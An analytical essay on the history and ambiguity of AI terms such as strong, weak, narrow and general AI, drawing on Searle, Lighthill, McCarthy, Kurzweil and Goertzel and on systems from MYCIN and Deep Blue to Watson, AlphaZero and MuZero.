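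Some people have tried to separate strong and weak AI from general and narrow AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), a standard vocabulary for AI from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, has a clause entitled "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI". It defines general AI as a system that handles "a broad range of tasks" satisfactorily and narrow AI as one that concentrates on defined tasks to solve a specific problem. Neither definition mentions a mind, and the standard adds in a note that, in AI, knowledge does not imply understanding. In Finland, Aalto University's course text *Defining Artificial Intelligence* also distinguishes narrow and general AI from "the philosophical debate about weak and strong AI". ISO's explainer for the public still conflates the two pairs.

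### The argument that the double meaning allows

Two meanings for one word do no harm if people keep track of them. They cause trouble in an argument like this, where S is some AI system:

1. S is weak AI.
2. Weak AI is limited in what it can do.
3. So S is limited in what it can do.

Each premise may be true in some sense of "weak AI", but the argument works only if both are true in the same sense. If "weak AI" means AI without a mind, Searle would accept the first premise for any system that merely runs a program. But the second premise then means that machines without minds are limited in what they can do, which Searle denied when he allowed that a mindless robot could do whatever a person does. If "weak AI" instead means AI with limited abilities, the second premise is true by definition, but the first is now the same as the conclusion, so nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept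 it. The argument seems to prove something only if the meaning of "weak AI" changes between the two premises, a mistake philosophers call equivocation.

Readers can easily confuse the two meanings of "weak AI" when they meet them in separate documents. A hospital manager deciding whether to test a language model on difficult diagnoses might read about the Chinese room, find the argument convincing and conclude that the model is weak AI. She might then look up "weak AI" in ISO's explainer, read that such systems are "confined to their programmed functions", and decide that a test would be a waste of time. Searle may be right about minds, and ISO is entitled to define its terms, but she has learned nothing about whether the model can diagnose patients.

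Someone could defend the second premise honestly by arguing that broad ability requires a mind. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI and related ideas, including Searle's and another that concludes a strong AI "would have to be conscious". If this means that an unconscious machine could never do certain things, it is a claim about the world that could turn out to be false. Together with the belief that no machine is conscious, it implies that machines will fail at those things. When a machine succeeds at one of them, a person who holds both beliefs has to give one up. Reclassifying the task as something that "only needs weak AI" avoids the choice, and if a person always does this, no result can count against the two beliefs.

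Enthusiasts can make the same mistake in reverse:

1. S can do nearly everything that a person can do, so S is strong AI.
2. Strong AI has a mind.
3. So S has a mind.

Here the first line uses the performance sense and the second uses Searle's. In 1980, before the words changed meaning, Searle had objected to a similar leap by defenders of the systems reply, who inferred understanding from correct answers. Broad ability may still be evidence of a mind, and many philosophers think that having a mind is just having the right kind of ability. But that view needs an argument, which a glossary definition doesn't provide. IBM's two explainers show how little the definitions settle. In the 2021 explainer, human-like consciousness comes with general ability, while in the other, emotions, needs and desires appear only with superintelligence. Neither explains why they would appear at that stage.

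### Two questions in place of one

The way out is to ask separately whether a system has a mind and how broad its abilities are. The two answers give four combinations:

| | Broad ability | Narrow ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Mind** | A person | A honeybee |
| **No mind** | The Chinese room, if Searle is right | A chess program |

In the sense that descends from Searle, "strong" applies to the top row and "weak" to the bottom, while in the performance sense "strong" applies to the left column and "weak" to the right. The two senses disagree only about the Chinese room and the honeybee. Both make a person strong and a chess program weak, so anyone who thinks only about people and chess programs can confuse the senses without getting a wrong answer. For most of the history of these words, those were roughly the only kinds of example people considered, because the machines that worked well had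 narrow abilities and people were the standard example of broad ones.

The Chinese room belongs on the left because Searle stipulated that its answers are as good as a native speaker's, and a native speaker can discuss almost anything. The room can't do physical tasks such as cooking, which would require his robot version. Those who think the whole system understands Chinese would move the room to the top row. Moving it would not change any of its answers, so people can disagree about the row while agreeing about the column.

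It is less clear which row the honeybee belongs in. Searle attributed intentionality to "human beings (and animals)" without mentioning insects, and many people doubt that a bee has a mind. Its abilities are narrow by human standards but more varied than Deep Blue's, since it can find its way home over miles of countryside and show other bees where the flowers are. A sceptic about insect minds would move the bee to the bottom row, but its abilities would be the same. Even the chess program's row is open to dispute, since McCarthy was willing to attribute beliefs to thermostats.

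The table leaves out how well a system does each task. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), George Musser treats this level of performance as separate from breadth. He points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely string a sentence together. "Limited" is therefore ambiguous even apart from questions about minds, because it can mean that a system does few things or that it does them badly.

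Questions about the mind have persisted even though "AGI" has replaced "strong AI". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean either superintelligence or something else, "like does it have a soul or is it conscious?" OpenAI had just announced that AGI might have arrived, or be close, with its new model Astra. A listener who takes the announcement as a claim about consciousness may reject it for Searle's reasons, and someone else may take that rejection to mean that Astra can't do much.

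## The meanings of narrow AI

How broad a machine's abilities are is a separate question from whether it is conscious. People usually call a machine without much breadth "narrow", but the word has at least four meanings, and a machine can be narrow in one sense but not another. People were sorting AI research in much the same way thirty years before they had the word.

### Lighthill's three categories

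In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for grants in AI, and it asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), divided the field into three categories:

- Category A was "advanced automation", which meant replacing people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading handwriting, translating or working out the structure of chemicals.
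- Category C was the use of computer models to study the central nervous system.
- Category B was a "bridge" between the other two, which he also called "building robots". A robot in his sense mimics some human abilities without doing a useful job, so the category included programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks.

Lighthill thought that A and C had some respectable achievements, though fewer than people had hoped. He thought that B had largely failed, and that without it there was no reason to treat AI as a single science.

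Lighthill's main evidence was that programs had worked when their programmers put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments, did well because people had studied the relevant chemistry with extreme care. Programs meant to solve problems of any kind had always disappointed, and Lighthill blamed the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has b options at each step and looks d steps ahead, it faces b^d possible sequences. With ten options, six steps give a million sequences and twelve steps give a trillion, so a computer a million times faster can look only twelve steps ahead instead of six. Knowledge of the particular problem helps because the program can use it to rule out options. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

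Lighthill also discounted AI's successes. The best chess programs of 1972 played about as well as a good county club player in England. They rated positions with a formula that people had written from their own understanding of chess, so Lighthill credited those people with the intelligence and the computer only with speed, reliability and obedience. He admired Terry Winograd's program, which could converse in English about blocks on a table, but he called Winograd's thesis on it "a triumph of human intelligence". If the intelligence comes from human knowledge of the game, a program without that knowledge should play badly, which anyone can test. In 1972, such a program would have played badly.

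In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that the three categories left out what he considered the main work of AI, the study of problem solving itself, independent of its uses and of brains. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Researchers could therefore learn something general from a specialised program, much as geneticists learn about heredity in other animals from fruit flies.

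McCarthy also disputed one of Lighthill's comparisons. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft, built by conventional engineering, which had satisfied the authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy pointed out that the system had radio signals to guide it and a straight, clear runway, whereas landing on an unprepared dirt strip, which might have cows on it, would need AI. The automatic system's task is much narrower, even though both are called "landing an aeroplane", because people have prepared the environment beforehand.

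He wrote that too many AI researchers got a computer to do something new and then published the result without explaining the mechanism behind it. He also doubted that better searching alone would produce master-level chess, and expected programs to need to recognise patterns and "chess ideas".

Lighthill forecast that AI would split over the next 25 years, with automation moving closer to engineering and the modelling of brains closer to psychology. He also reported a general opinion, which proved correct, that nobody would build a highly general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century. Open Philanthropy (2016) found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machine intelligence as a medium-term possibility. The excitement about AI that returned in the early 1980s seems to have been about commercial programs for specialised work.

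### Brittle expert systems

These programs were expert systems, meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge. One of the best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, describes how it worked. The doctor typed single words or set phrases in reply to questions about the patient's symptoms and laboratory results. MYCIN's knowledge was a set of rules, each with a pattern and an action. It carried out a rule's action when the pattern matched the facts collected so far, and used these rules to arrive at a course of antibiotics. It scored better than medical students, interns and practising doctors, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease who had to work in the same way.

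If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before that, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea that also needs treatment. MYCIN had information about bacteria, tests and antibiotics, but none about illness or death.

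McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually didn't recognise their own limits. MYCIN, for example, gave dangerous advice about a bacterial infection, which looked like its own subject, and gave no sign that the case was beyond it. Its inability to play chess wouldn't have drawn complaints. The word "brittle" is useful because it helps people anticipate failure in situations the designers didn't foresee.

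Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed a remedy in *CYC*. They observed that people fall back on more general knowledge, including analogies from distant subjects, when their specialised knowledge runs out. A doctor with no other ideas might think of a disease as an enemy army and look for ways to contain it. CYC was to have an enormous store of facts and common sense so that it could do the same. The three expected to spend the next decade building this store, but Lenat was still working on CYC when he died in 2023.

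Lighthill had found that programs succeeded because of detailed knowledge of one subject, and Lenat's group thought that they failed because they had no other knowledge. Both can be right. MYCIN also shows that a program need not be narrow in every part. Its rules were narrow, but the general scheme known as EMYCIN, which matched patterns to facts, was not specific to bacteria.

### How "narrow" changed from credit to discount

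Around 2001 several people were looking for words for this kind of specialisation. *Webmind* (Goertzel, 2001) contrasted work on "highly specialized problems" with what it called "Real AI". In August 2002, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) described a range of systems from the flexible to the "narrowly domain-specific". In a talk printed five years later, Goertzel (2007) said he believed he had picked up the term "narrow AI" from one of Ray Kurzweil's books.

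Kurzweil was using the phrase "narrow AI" by September 2002. Goertzel remembers him contrasting it with "strong AI" in about 2002, but the book usually quoted for the phrase, *The Singularity Is Near*, came out in 2005. Goertzel either found the phrase in an earlier book or misremembered where he had read it.

In 2002 Kurzweil used "narrow AI" to defend the field. He cited hundreds of working systems, said they were becoming less narrow, and described strong AI as the culmination of the same work. He made a similar case in August 2005 in a Forbes essay, "Long Live AI" (Kurzweil Library, 2005), which *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes at length. Narrow AI, he wrote, "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". He said it was already routing emails, diagnosing heart disease, landing aircraft and investing a trillion dollars, that civilisation would grind to a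 halt without it, and that all these uses had been research projects a couple of decades earlier. Kurzweil was resisting the AI effect by insisting that software which worked was still AI.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil defines narrow AI as performing a useful function "that once required human intelligence", and doing so at least as well as people do. Chess programs that only reached club standard would not have qualified. Pennachin and Goertzel's definition was less demanding, requiring only that a program show intelligence in some specialised area.

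The word "once" in Kurzweil's definition means that a task joins the list of things narrow AI can do when a machine learns to do it. This is harmless if the list is read as a list of achievements. But if a reader takes it for a list of tasks that never needed much intelligence, no further success can change that opinion, because each one is just added to the list.

Goertzel's talk already used "narrow" both to describe the scope of programs and to discount their achievements. He called Deep Blue and the Stanford team's race-winning driverless car "great programs" and said he was excited about them. But he added that each did "one particular thing" without understanding its context, and that such work had contributed little towards general AI. Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a popular history, classes all the programs of its day as narrow, including software that recommends umbrellas to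 people who have bought rain boots. It also attributes to Searle the view that AI is by definition "adept at one task". Searle did not argue this, since the man in his Chinese room can answer questions on any subject.

Kurzweil expected narrow AI to "become less narrow" until it matched human beings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticise this picture for arranging all intelligence along one line, with narrow AI below people and superintelligence above them. That line puts Deep Blue below people, although it beat the best of them at chess. They argue that any way of weighing one ability against another is arbitrary, so no single scale can rank all systems.

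Their argument still allows one system to be called less narrow than another. If system Y can do everything system X can and something else as well, Y is broader than X however one weighs the tasks. The difficulty arises when each can do something the other can't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of a self-driving car and a chess program. The car couldn't make a legal move if someone held a chessboard in front of its camera, and the chess program couldn't find its way to city hall, so it makes little sense to ask which is narrower.

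### Four ways to be narrow

People who call a system narrow may mean any of these things:

- It is narrow in purpose if its makers built it for one job.
- It is narrow in training if it learned from one kind of data or by pursuing one objective.
- It is narrow in ability if it can do only one kind of thing.
- It is narrow in transfer if what it has learned on one task doesn't help it with another.

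A system's purpose and training are facts about its history, and they don't always show what it can do now or whether its abilities transfer. Deep Blue was narrow in all of these respects. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, which is about as narrow as an objective can be, yet it can do a great many things.

A system can also be narrow in one sense and broad in another. A laptop with a chess program, a calculator and a translator has several abilities, but it is narrow in transfer because playing chess does not improve its translations. A system with only one ability can still learn things that are useful for other tasks. In 2017 researchers at Stanford took a neural network that could only sort ordinary photographs into categories and trained it further to recognise skin cancers. Much of what it had learned from the ordinary photographs was useful for the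 new task.

Transfer is something one can measure. Let n be the amount of practice a system needs to reach some standard at a task, and let m be the amount it needs if it has already learned a different task. The ratio

n / m

is 1 if the earlier learning made no difference and 4 if it cut the practice needed to a quarter. It can also fall below 1, if the earlier learning got in the way. Someone who plays chess well will probably learn shogi, its Japanese relative, faster than someone who has never played a board game. To say that a system is narrow in transfer is to say that this ratio would be close to 1 or lower for most pairs of tasks, and nobody can know that without trying some.

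Kriuk's book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses "narrow" in a way that fits none of these meanings. Kriuk accepts that today's large models can write poetry, summarise law and debug programs, often as well as a competent person. But he or she holds that making them larger produces only "broader narrow intelligence", because people still have to choose the models' settings and structure. For example, a large neural network doesn't turn into a decision tree, a much simpler kind of program, when a decision tree would suit the problem better.

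Kriuk's criterion is the number of settings that a human has to specify. People can check this, which is more than most critics offer. But a human brain doesn't turn into a decision tree either, and nobody calls people narrow for that reason. Dependence on human designers is worth discussing under its own name, because if "narrow" covers it, the word can apply to a system no matter how many tasks it learns.

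### Deep Blue

Deep Blue is the standard example of narrow AI, and it deserves to be. IBM built it to beat Garry Kasparov, and much of its knowledge of chess was in the hardware, on 480 chips designed to generate and rate chess moves. It worked roughly like this:

1. The machine listed its own legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its answers to those replies, and so on for many moves ahead.
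2. It rated the positions at the end of these lines with a sum of the form w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f measured some feature of the position, such as how exposed a king was, and each w was the weight given to that feature.
3. It worked backwards from these ratings, assuming that each player would always choose the move that was best for that player, and so found its own best move.

According to Distillations, Deep Blue could examine 200 million possibilities a second, and its ratings drew on the knowledge of the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The design closely resembles the one Lighthill described in 1972, but is far faster. His reasons for discounting the programs of his day therefore apply about as well to Deep Blue. McCarthy had expected master-level play to require more than improved searching, but Deep Blue achieved it with a very large amount of searching and a carefully made formula.

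Deep Blue was narrow in purpose, ability and transfer. The question of narrow training hardly applies, because people had supplied most of its knowledge directly. As expected of a narrow system, it never played another game. It had no means of learning one such as draughts, even slowly or badly.

The label could even have helped Kasparov. During the first game Deep Blue made a sacrifice that looked senseless, and he wondered whether a person had intervened or the machine had been creative. Distillations reports that both possibilities unsettled him during the deciding game and contributed to the blunder that lost him the match. Many years later Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, explained that the program had failed to settle on a best move and a safeguard had made it play one at random.

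Voss thought that Deep Blue won because it was narrow. He wrote that, other things being equal, it would not have become champion if IBM had also designed it to learn languages, direct air traffic and diagnose illness. This is plausible for a machine with a fixed budget and special chips, but it doesn't follow that a more general method of building chess programs would produce weaker programs.

### Watson after *Jeopardy!*

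In 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful contestants in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson analysed each clue, searched a large store of text for possible answers, and scored the candidates with more than a hundred different techniques. Some of these checked whether an answer was the right kind of thing, and others looked for passages that supported it. Watson combined the scores into a confidence level and buzzed only if it was high enough.

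IBM built Watson to win a quiz, so its purpose was narrow. Its ability is harder to describe, because the clues could be about opera, rivers or chemistry but always called for a short answer that somebody already knew. Watson could also make odd mistakes, such as answering a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" with Toronto, though with low confidence.

Watson's breadth of subjects gave people some reason to hope that it would do well in medicine, and IBM encouraged them, but the results were poor. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved its Watson project after spending about $62 million, according to an audit by the University of Texas. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson for Oncology, a product that specialists had trained largely on hypothetical patients. Results were more encouraging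 at a hospital in Bengaluru, where Watson's advice agreed with the specialists' in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, though agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients did any better. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

Anyone who called Watson narrow in 2011 and predicted that it would struggle outside the quiz would have been right. It is less clear that its later trouble in medicine was a failure of transfer in the sense of n / m. IBM's engineers adapted the quiz technology and retrained it to make Watson for Oncology, so that product's failure is better evidence of how well their methods suited medicine than of what the original machine had learned.

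Like McCarthy's two landings, the two jobs also differ in how much people have prepared the problem in advance. Quiz writers make sure that each clue has one correct answer, which is usually somewhere in print. A cancer patient's records may be incomplete or contradictory, and there may be no treatment that every specialist would call correct.

### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Go is a severe case of Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means about 1.5 million sequences in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go. It is also hard to write a formula that rates a Go position. AlphaGo used neural networks for both problems. One suggested promising moves, so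 the program could ignore most others, and another estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them on games between strong human players and then on games the program played against itself.

AlphaGo was narrow in all four senses. A critic in 2016 could safely have predicted that it would never play chess. But a critic who predicted that the method would work only for Go would have been wrong by the end of 2017, when DeepMind presented AlphaZero. This program had no human games to learn from. DeepMind gave it the rules of a game and a network that began with random settings, and it improved by playing itself:

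1. For each position the network produced a set of probabilities p for the possible moves and a forecast v of the result.
2. The program used these to guide a search, which gave a better set of probabilities, π.
3. It played the game to the end and recorded the result, z.
4. It adjusted the network to reduce the quantity (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where the sum runs over the possible moves. (The full version has another term, which keeps the network's settings small.)

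The first part of this quantity is small when the network has predicted the result correctly, and the second is small when it gives high probability to the moves that the search ended up favouring. Nothing in the procedure refers to features of a particular game, such as kings, pawns or territory.

AlphaZero beat the leading programs of the day at chess, shogi and Go. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, a conventional program, examined some 60 million. Lighthill's discount fails here because, although people had supplied the rules and the method of learning, the program had worked out for itself how to judge a position. AlphaZero fits McCarthy's expectations better than the 1997 result did, since its strength depended heavily on recognising patterns. Programs can now play chess better than any human being in at least two ways, only one of which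 he had expected.

Whether AlphaZero was narrow depends on whether the name means the method or a trained network. DeepMind used one method for three games but trained a separate network for each. The chess network couldn't play shogi and was as narrow in ability as Deep Blue, but the method was much broader. Because "AlphaZero" refers to both, an enthusiast could correctly say that it had mastered three games, and a critic could correctly say that no trained system had mastered more than one.

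The results don't measure transfer, because DeepMind started each network from random settings instead of starting the shogi network from the one that had learned chess. These experiments therefore give no value for n / m, and they don't show whether knowledge of chess would have helped with shogi.

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, could plan without being given the rules. AlphaZero had used them to work out what position each move would lead to. MuZero instead learned a model that turned its observations into an internal state and predicted how each action would change that state and what reward would follow. It then searched among these predictions. It was still given the legal moves for the actual position on the board. MuZero played chess, shogi and Go at about AlphaZero's level or slightly better, and the same method achieved the best results to date on a collection of 57 Atari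 video games. DeepMind again trained it separately for each game.

MuZero scored zero on one of the 57 Atari games it was tested on, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must get a long series of actions right before earning any points. Calling MuZero "narrow" would not have helped anyone predict this, since it did very well on dozens of other video games. It would have been more useful to know that MuZero learned from rewards, and so was likely to struggle with a game in which the first reward takes a long time to reach.

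The three programs fit Kurzweil's view that narrow AI would become less narrow through more work of the same kind. DeepMind began with a Go program and removed first the human games, then the features specific to Go, and then the rules. But Kurzweil had expected the broadening to come partly from "combining multiple methods into intricate architectures". Watson, which used about a hundred scoring techniques, fit that description much better, but it did badly when IBM applied it to medicine. AlphaGo's successors became broader as DeepMind made them simpler. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the comparison is uneven because cancer is harder to simplify than shogi.

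DeepMind's method became broader, but the company still had to train a new network from scratch for each game. A person who learns shogi after chess, by contrast, can play both.

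## The coinage of artificial general intelligence and what it claimed

People who wanted a machine that could learn one skill after another, as a chess player can take up shogi, had no settled name for it until the early 2000s. They then adopted "artificial general intelligence", a term that had already appeared in a paper about war.

### Gubrud's replacement for the brain

Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, considered what would happen if rival countries had microscopic machines that could copy themselves and build weapons. He feared an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Advanced AI could have much the same effect, he argued, because the scale of war had always depended on people, who get tired, make mistakes and go home to rest. What had always been missing was "a general replacement for the human brain". He used "advanced artificial general intelligence"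 for AI systems that would supply one:

- They would match or exceed the brain "in complexity and speed".
- They could acquire general knowledge and reason with it.
- They could do nearly any industrial or military job that otherwise needs human intelligence, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

Gubrud, who was at the University of Maryland, added that such systems need not be conscious. He thus separated what a system can do from whether it has a mind, which people who used "strong AI" often failed to do. He didn't name an opposite of general AI or belittle the programs of his day. He wrote that computers were already replacing brains in many lines of work, and he expected them to equal brains of the same cost within a few decades.

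### A title for a book

In about 2002, Goertzel and Pennachin were collecting papers by people who hoped to build thinking machines, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew this title was too controversial because it implied that other people's AI, and some of his own, wasn't real. In AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI*, he recalls that he was also using machine learning to analyse genetic data and the mood of chat messages, which he regarded as real AI of a different kind.

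Goertzel asked friends for suggestions by email. They considered "broad AI" and "wide AI", among others, and Goertzel disliked "strong AI", partly because philosophers were already using it. Accounts differ slightly on who came up with "artificial general intelligence". In 2011, Goertzel credited Shane Legg, a former employee who had since co-founded DeepMind. On a podcast, he was unsure whether it was Legg or Peter Voss, and suspected that each of them thought he had invented the term. Voss told Intel's podcast InTechnology that he, Legg and Goertzel had decided on it together.

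Springer lists Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* as a hardback published on 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007, though Goertzel and Voss both date the book to 2005. In Springer's description, the editors "christen" a body of research that had never had a name. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later.

In Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), Legg explains that he meant the phrase as the name of a field of study. A typical AI program of the time did one thing, such as playing poker or turning text into speech, and he wanted a phrase for the older dream of a machine that could reason, write poetry and do mathematics. People online soon began to ask when AGI would arrive. A field can do without an agreed definition of its subject, as biology has long done without one for life, but that question treats AGI as a thing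 somebody could build, so it needs a definition. Legg now thinks that perhaps he should have given one.

The name had a further attraction for Legg and Voss, because psychologists already spoke of "general intelligence", or the g factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to something the tests have in common. In the simplest version, a person's score on test i is

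xᵢ = aᵢg + eᵢ,

where g is the person's general ability, aᵢ is how heavily the test depends on it, and eᵢ covers everything peculiar to that test. This is a theory about differences between people, and it doesn't measure breadth. Two people with very different values of g may both be able to cook, drive and read a map. If someone tested a thousand chess programs on openings and endgames, the scores would probably go together too, and the programs would have a g of their own without being able to do anything but play chess. Pennachin and Goertzel acknowledged that psychologists disputed g even among human beings. It gave AGI a respectable relative but not a definition.

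### What the editors required

Pennachin and Goertzel defined AGI in their opening chapter as a program that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains" and that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". It is surprising that they included worries and feelings, since Goertzel had avoided "strong AI" partly because of its philosophical meaning. Including them is also hard to reconcile with the editors' later remark that intelligence "is about what, not how". Someone who took the definition literally could deny that a machine was an AGI because it never worried, no matter how much it could do. In 2025, Legg defined AGI as an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do", without mentioning feelings.

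The chapter also contains a more useful list. To resemble human intelligence roughly, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote, an AGI should be able to:

1. solve problems without being restricted to one domain, "in the same sense that a human can";
2. "most probably", solve problems in some particular domains especially efficiently;
3. use its general and specialised abilities together;
4. learn from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers;
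5. become better at solving new types of problem as it gains experience.

The editors included special efficiency in some domains in their account of general intelligence because people have it. Much of the human brain is devoted to vision, language, movement and social life, and the editors guessed that any AGI with similarly limited resources would also have specialities. On this view, a machine with a speciality is narrow only if it can do nothing else.

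The demand for improvement at new types of problem goes beyond ordinary transfer. Suppose a system meets a series of unfamiliar tasks. Let nₖ be the practice it would need to learn the kth task from scratch, and mₖ the practice it needs after learning all the earlier ones. Transfer helps whenever nₖ / mₖ is above 1, but if the system is getting better at learning, the ratio should tend to rise as k grows. The ratio is undefined for Deep Blue, which couldn't learn, and unknown for AlphaZero, because each of its networks learned only one game.

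In his talk of early 2007, Goertzel gave more concrete examples. An AGI should be able to learn a game by example and work out the rules, or go to a new country and pick up the language and customs. MuZero later did much of the first, though again each network learned only one game. Goertzel can't be accused of devising these criteria to exclude a machine that had already succeeded. But it is harder to say when a system meets them, because he didn't specify how many games or countries it would have to master, and he called the definition "kind of fuzzy".

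In the chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel also endorsed a much simpler standard, calling the Turing test "a sufficient but not necessary criterion" for AGI. By that standard, GPT-4.5 should have qualified when it passed in 2025, unless they had a harder version of the test in mind. But Voss has argued that language models fall short of AGI because they can't update their core knowledge as they go along. If he is right, a model can pass the Turing test while lacking abilities on the editors' list. In 2007 no machine met either standard, so the editors didn't have to choose between them.

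### The General Problem Solver and other reclassified work

According to Pennachin and Goertzel, AGI "was the original focus of the AI field", and most researchers had given it up because it was so difficult. This account of the history is fair. The field's founders hoped to build machines that could think and learn as people do. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play "office politics". In the same article, Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to return to the founders' goal after projects like Deep Blue.

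The term also changed the standing of people who had nothing to do with the book. Someone who wrote programs for medical diagnosis in 1990 was working on AI. Under the new scheme, that work was narrow AI, and Goertzel's contributors had inherited the founders' project. Joanna Bryson, who was an AI researcher at the time and now teaches ethics and technology, told Scientific American that AGI could be seen as "a pejorative", since it implied that everyone outside the group was wasting effort on frivolous aims. The editors did write that AGI, not narrow AI, was "properly the primary focus" of the field. They were also responding to insults from other researchers, who treated AGI as if it were a perpetual motion machine.

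One program on the wrong side of the new line had "general" in its name. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s, and it worked roughly like this:

1. It compared the present situation with the goal and picked out a difference between them.
2. It looked for an action that would reduce the difference.
3. If something prevented that action, it made removing the obstacle a new goal and started again.

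In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs the program would aim to move the largest, find two others on top of it, and make moving those its new goal. The shortest solution takes seven moves, or 2ⁿ − 1 for n discs. The program could also solve puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit. (The answer is 526485 + 197485 = 723970.)

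Pennachin and Goertzel objected that the program's puzzles "are not really general problems – there is no learning involved". This combines two complaints, that the puzzles are too small and tidy to show breadth and that the program doesn't learn. Learning is separate from breadth, because someone with severe amnesia may learn very little and still be able to cook, do arithmetic and give directions. By "general", the program's makers meant that one procedure could solve different puzzles, once a person had described each puzzle in a suitable form. I think Pennachin and Goertzel were right that this falls well short of human generality, and learning matters because it would let a machine do more of that preparation itself. But they were applying a new standard for the word, which the program's makers had not been trying to meet.

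Later in the chapter, the editors reported "highly successful results" on the same puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, for a system called OOPS. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a contributor to the book, had designed OOPS to run many possible programs in turn, give more time to the promising ones and store its solutions for reuse. Praising OOPS for solving the puzzle can be defended, though it looks like favouritism. Solving a puzzle is better evidence of generality when the system searches among all possible programs and can build on what it found before than when a person has to set out the relevant differences and actions. The editors also admitted that OOPS had so far had only "limited narrow-AI success".

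They were more forgiving of ambitious projects that had failed. They considered Japan's Fifth Generation project a serious attempt at general AI that failed because it lacked a theory of the mind, and they regretted that other researchers had concluded that such projects were a bad idea. Their diagnosis may be correct, but if specialised successes are weak evidence about the prospects for AGI, and the failure of a general project shows only that it had the wrong theory, few results could change anyone's opinion. To their credit, they expected many of their own contributors to turn out to be seriously wrong.

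### Why specialised work might not add up

Everyone could agree that Deep Blue was narrow, but Pennachin and Goertzel also claimed that such research did less than people thought to bring general machines closer. They wrote that most AI researchers took for granted that solving narrowly defined problems in isolation contributes significantly to creating "real AI". Pennachin and Goertzel accepted this "to a certain extent" but thought it "not so true as is commonly believed".

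Goertzel said in his talk that people in the 1960s had expected programs like Deep Blue, Google or the algebra program Mathematica to be big steps towards machines that really think. In his view, the programs had turned out to be useful tools, but it was "not quite accurate" to call them stepping stones. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected narrow AI to broaden gradually until it matched human beings.

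The main reason the editors gave is that the best way to build one part of a mind by itself is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. Suppose a general system has k parts, and let dᵢ be the design for part i. A specialist in part i looks for the design with the highest score sᵢ(dᵢ) on some test of that part alone. Putting the winning designs together would produce the best whole if, for example, the quality of the whole were simply the sum

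S(d₁, …, dₖ) = s₁(d₁) + … + sₖ(dₖ).

If the value of one design depends on the others, the designs that win individually may work poorly together. Deep Blue's chess chips are an extreme case. They were excellent for examining chess positions, but they would be no help to a system that also had to follow a conversation about chess.

The editors were building a system called Novamente, which drew on several schools of AI, and had concluded that one can't simply connect modules from different schools. Most of the ideas had to be "reinvented" before they would work in a common framework. This is first-hand evidence that combining parts is hard. But Novamente had not produced a general intelligence, so their work didn't establish that reinventing the parts was the way to get one.

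In an argument that recalls Lighthill's, Voss said that when Deep Blue played chess, the intelligence belonged to the engineers who had worked out how to make a computer do it. Such a project produces a good chess program that can't even learn draughts, but its engineers can apply what they learned to the next project. Bryson told Scientific American that many "narrow" goals, including game playing, did later help to advance machine intelligence.

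The claim was also difficult to judge in 2007, because no AGI existed and nobody knew how to build one, so nobody could tell whether chess research was a step towards it. Fifty years of mostly specialised work had not led to AGI, which is some evidence for the editors' view, but the general projects had much the same record. By the editors' own account, none of the approaches in the book had been "terribly successful yet, in AGI terms", and several had shown practical value only in specialised domains.

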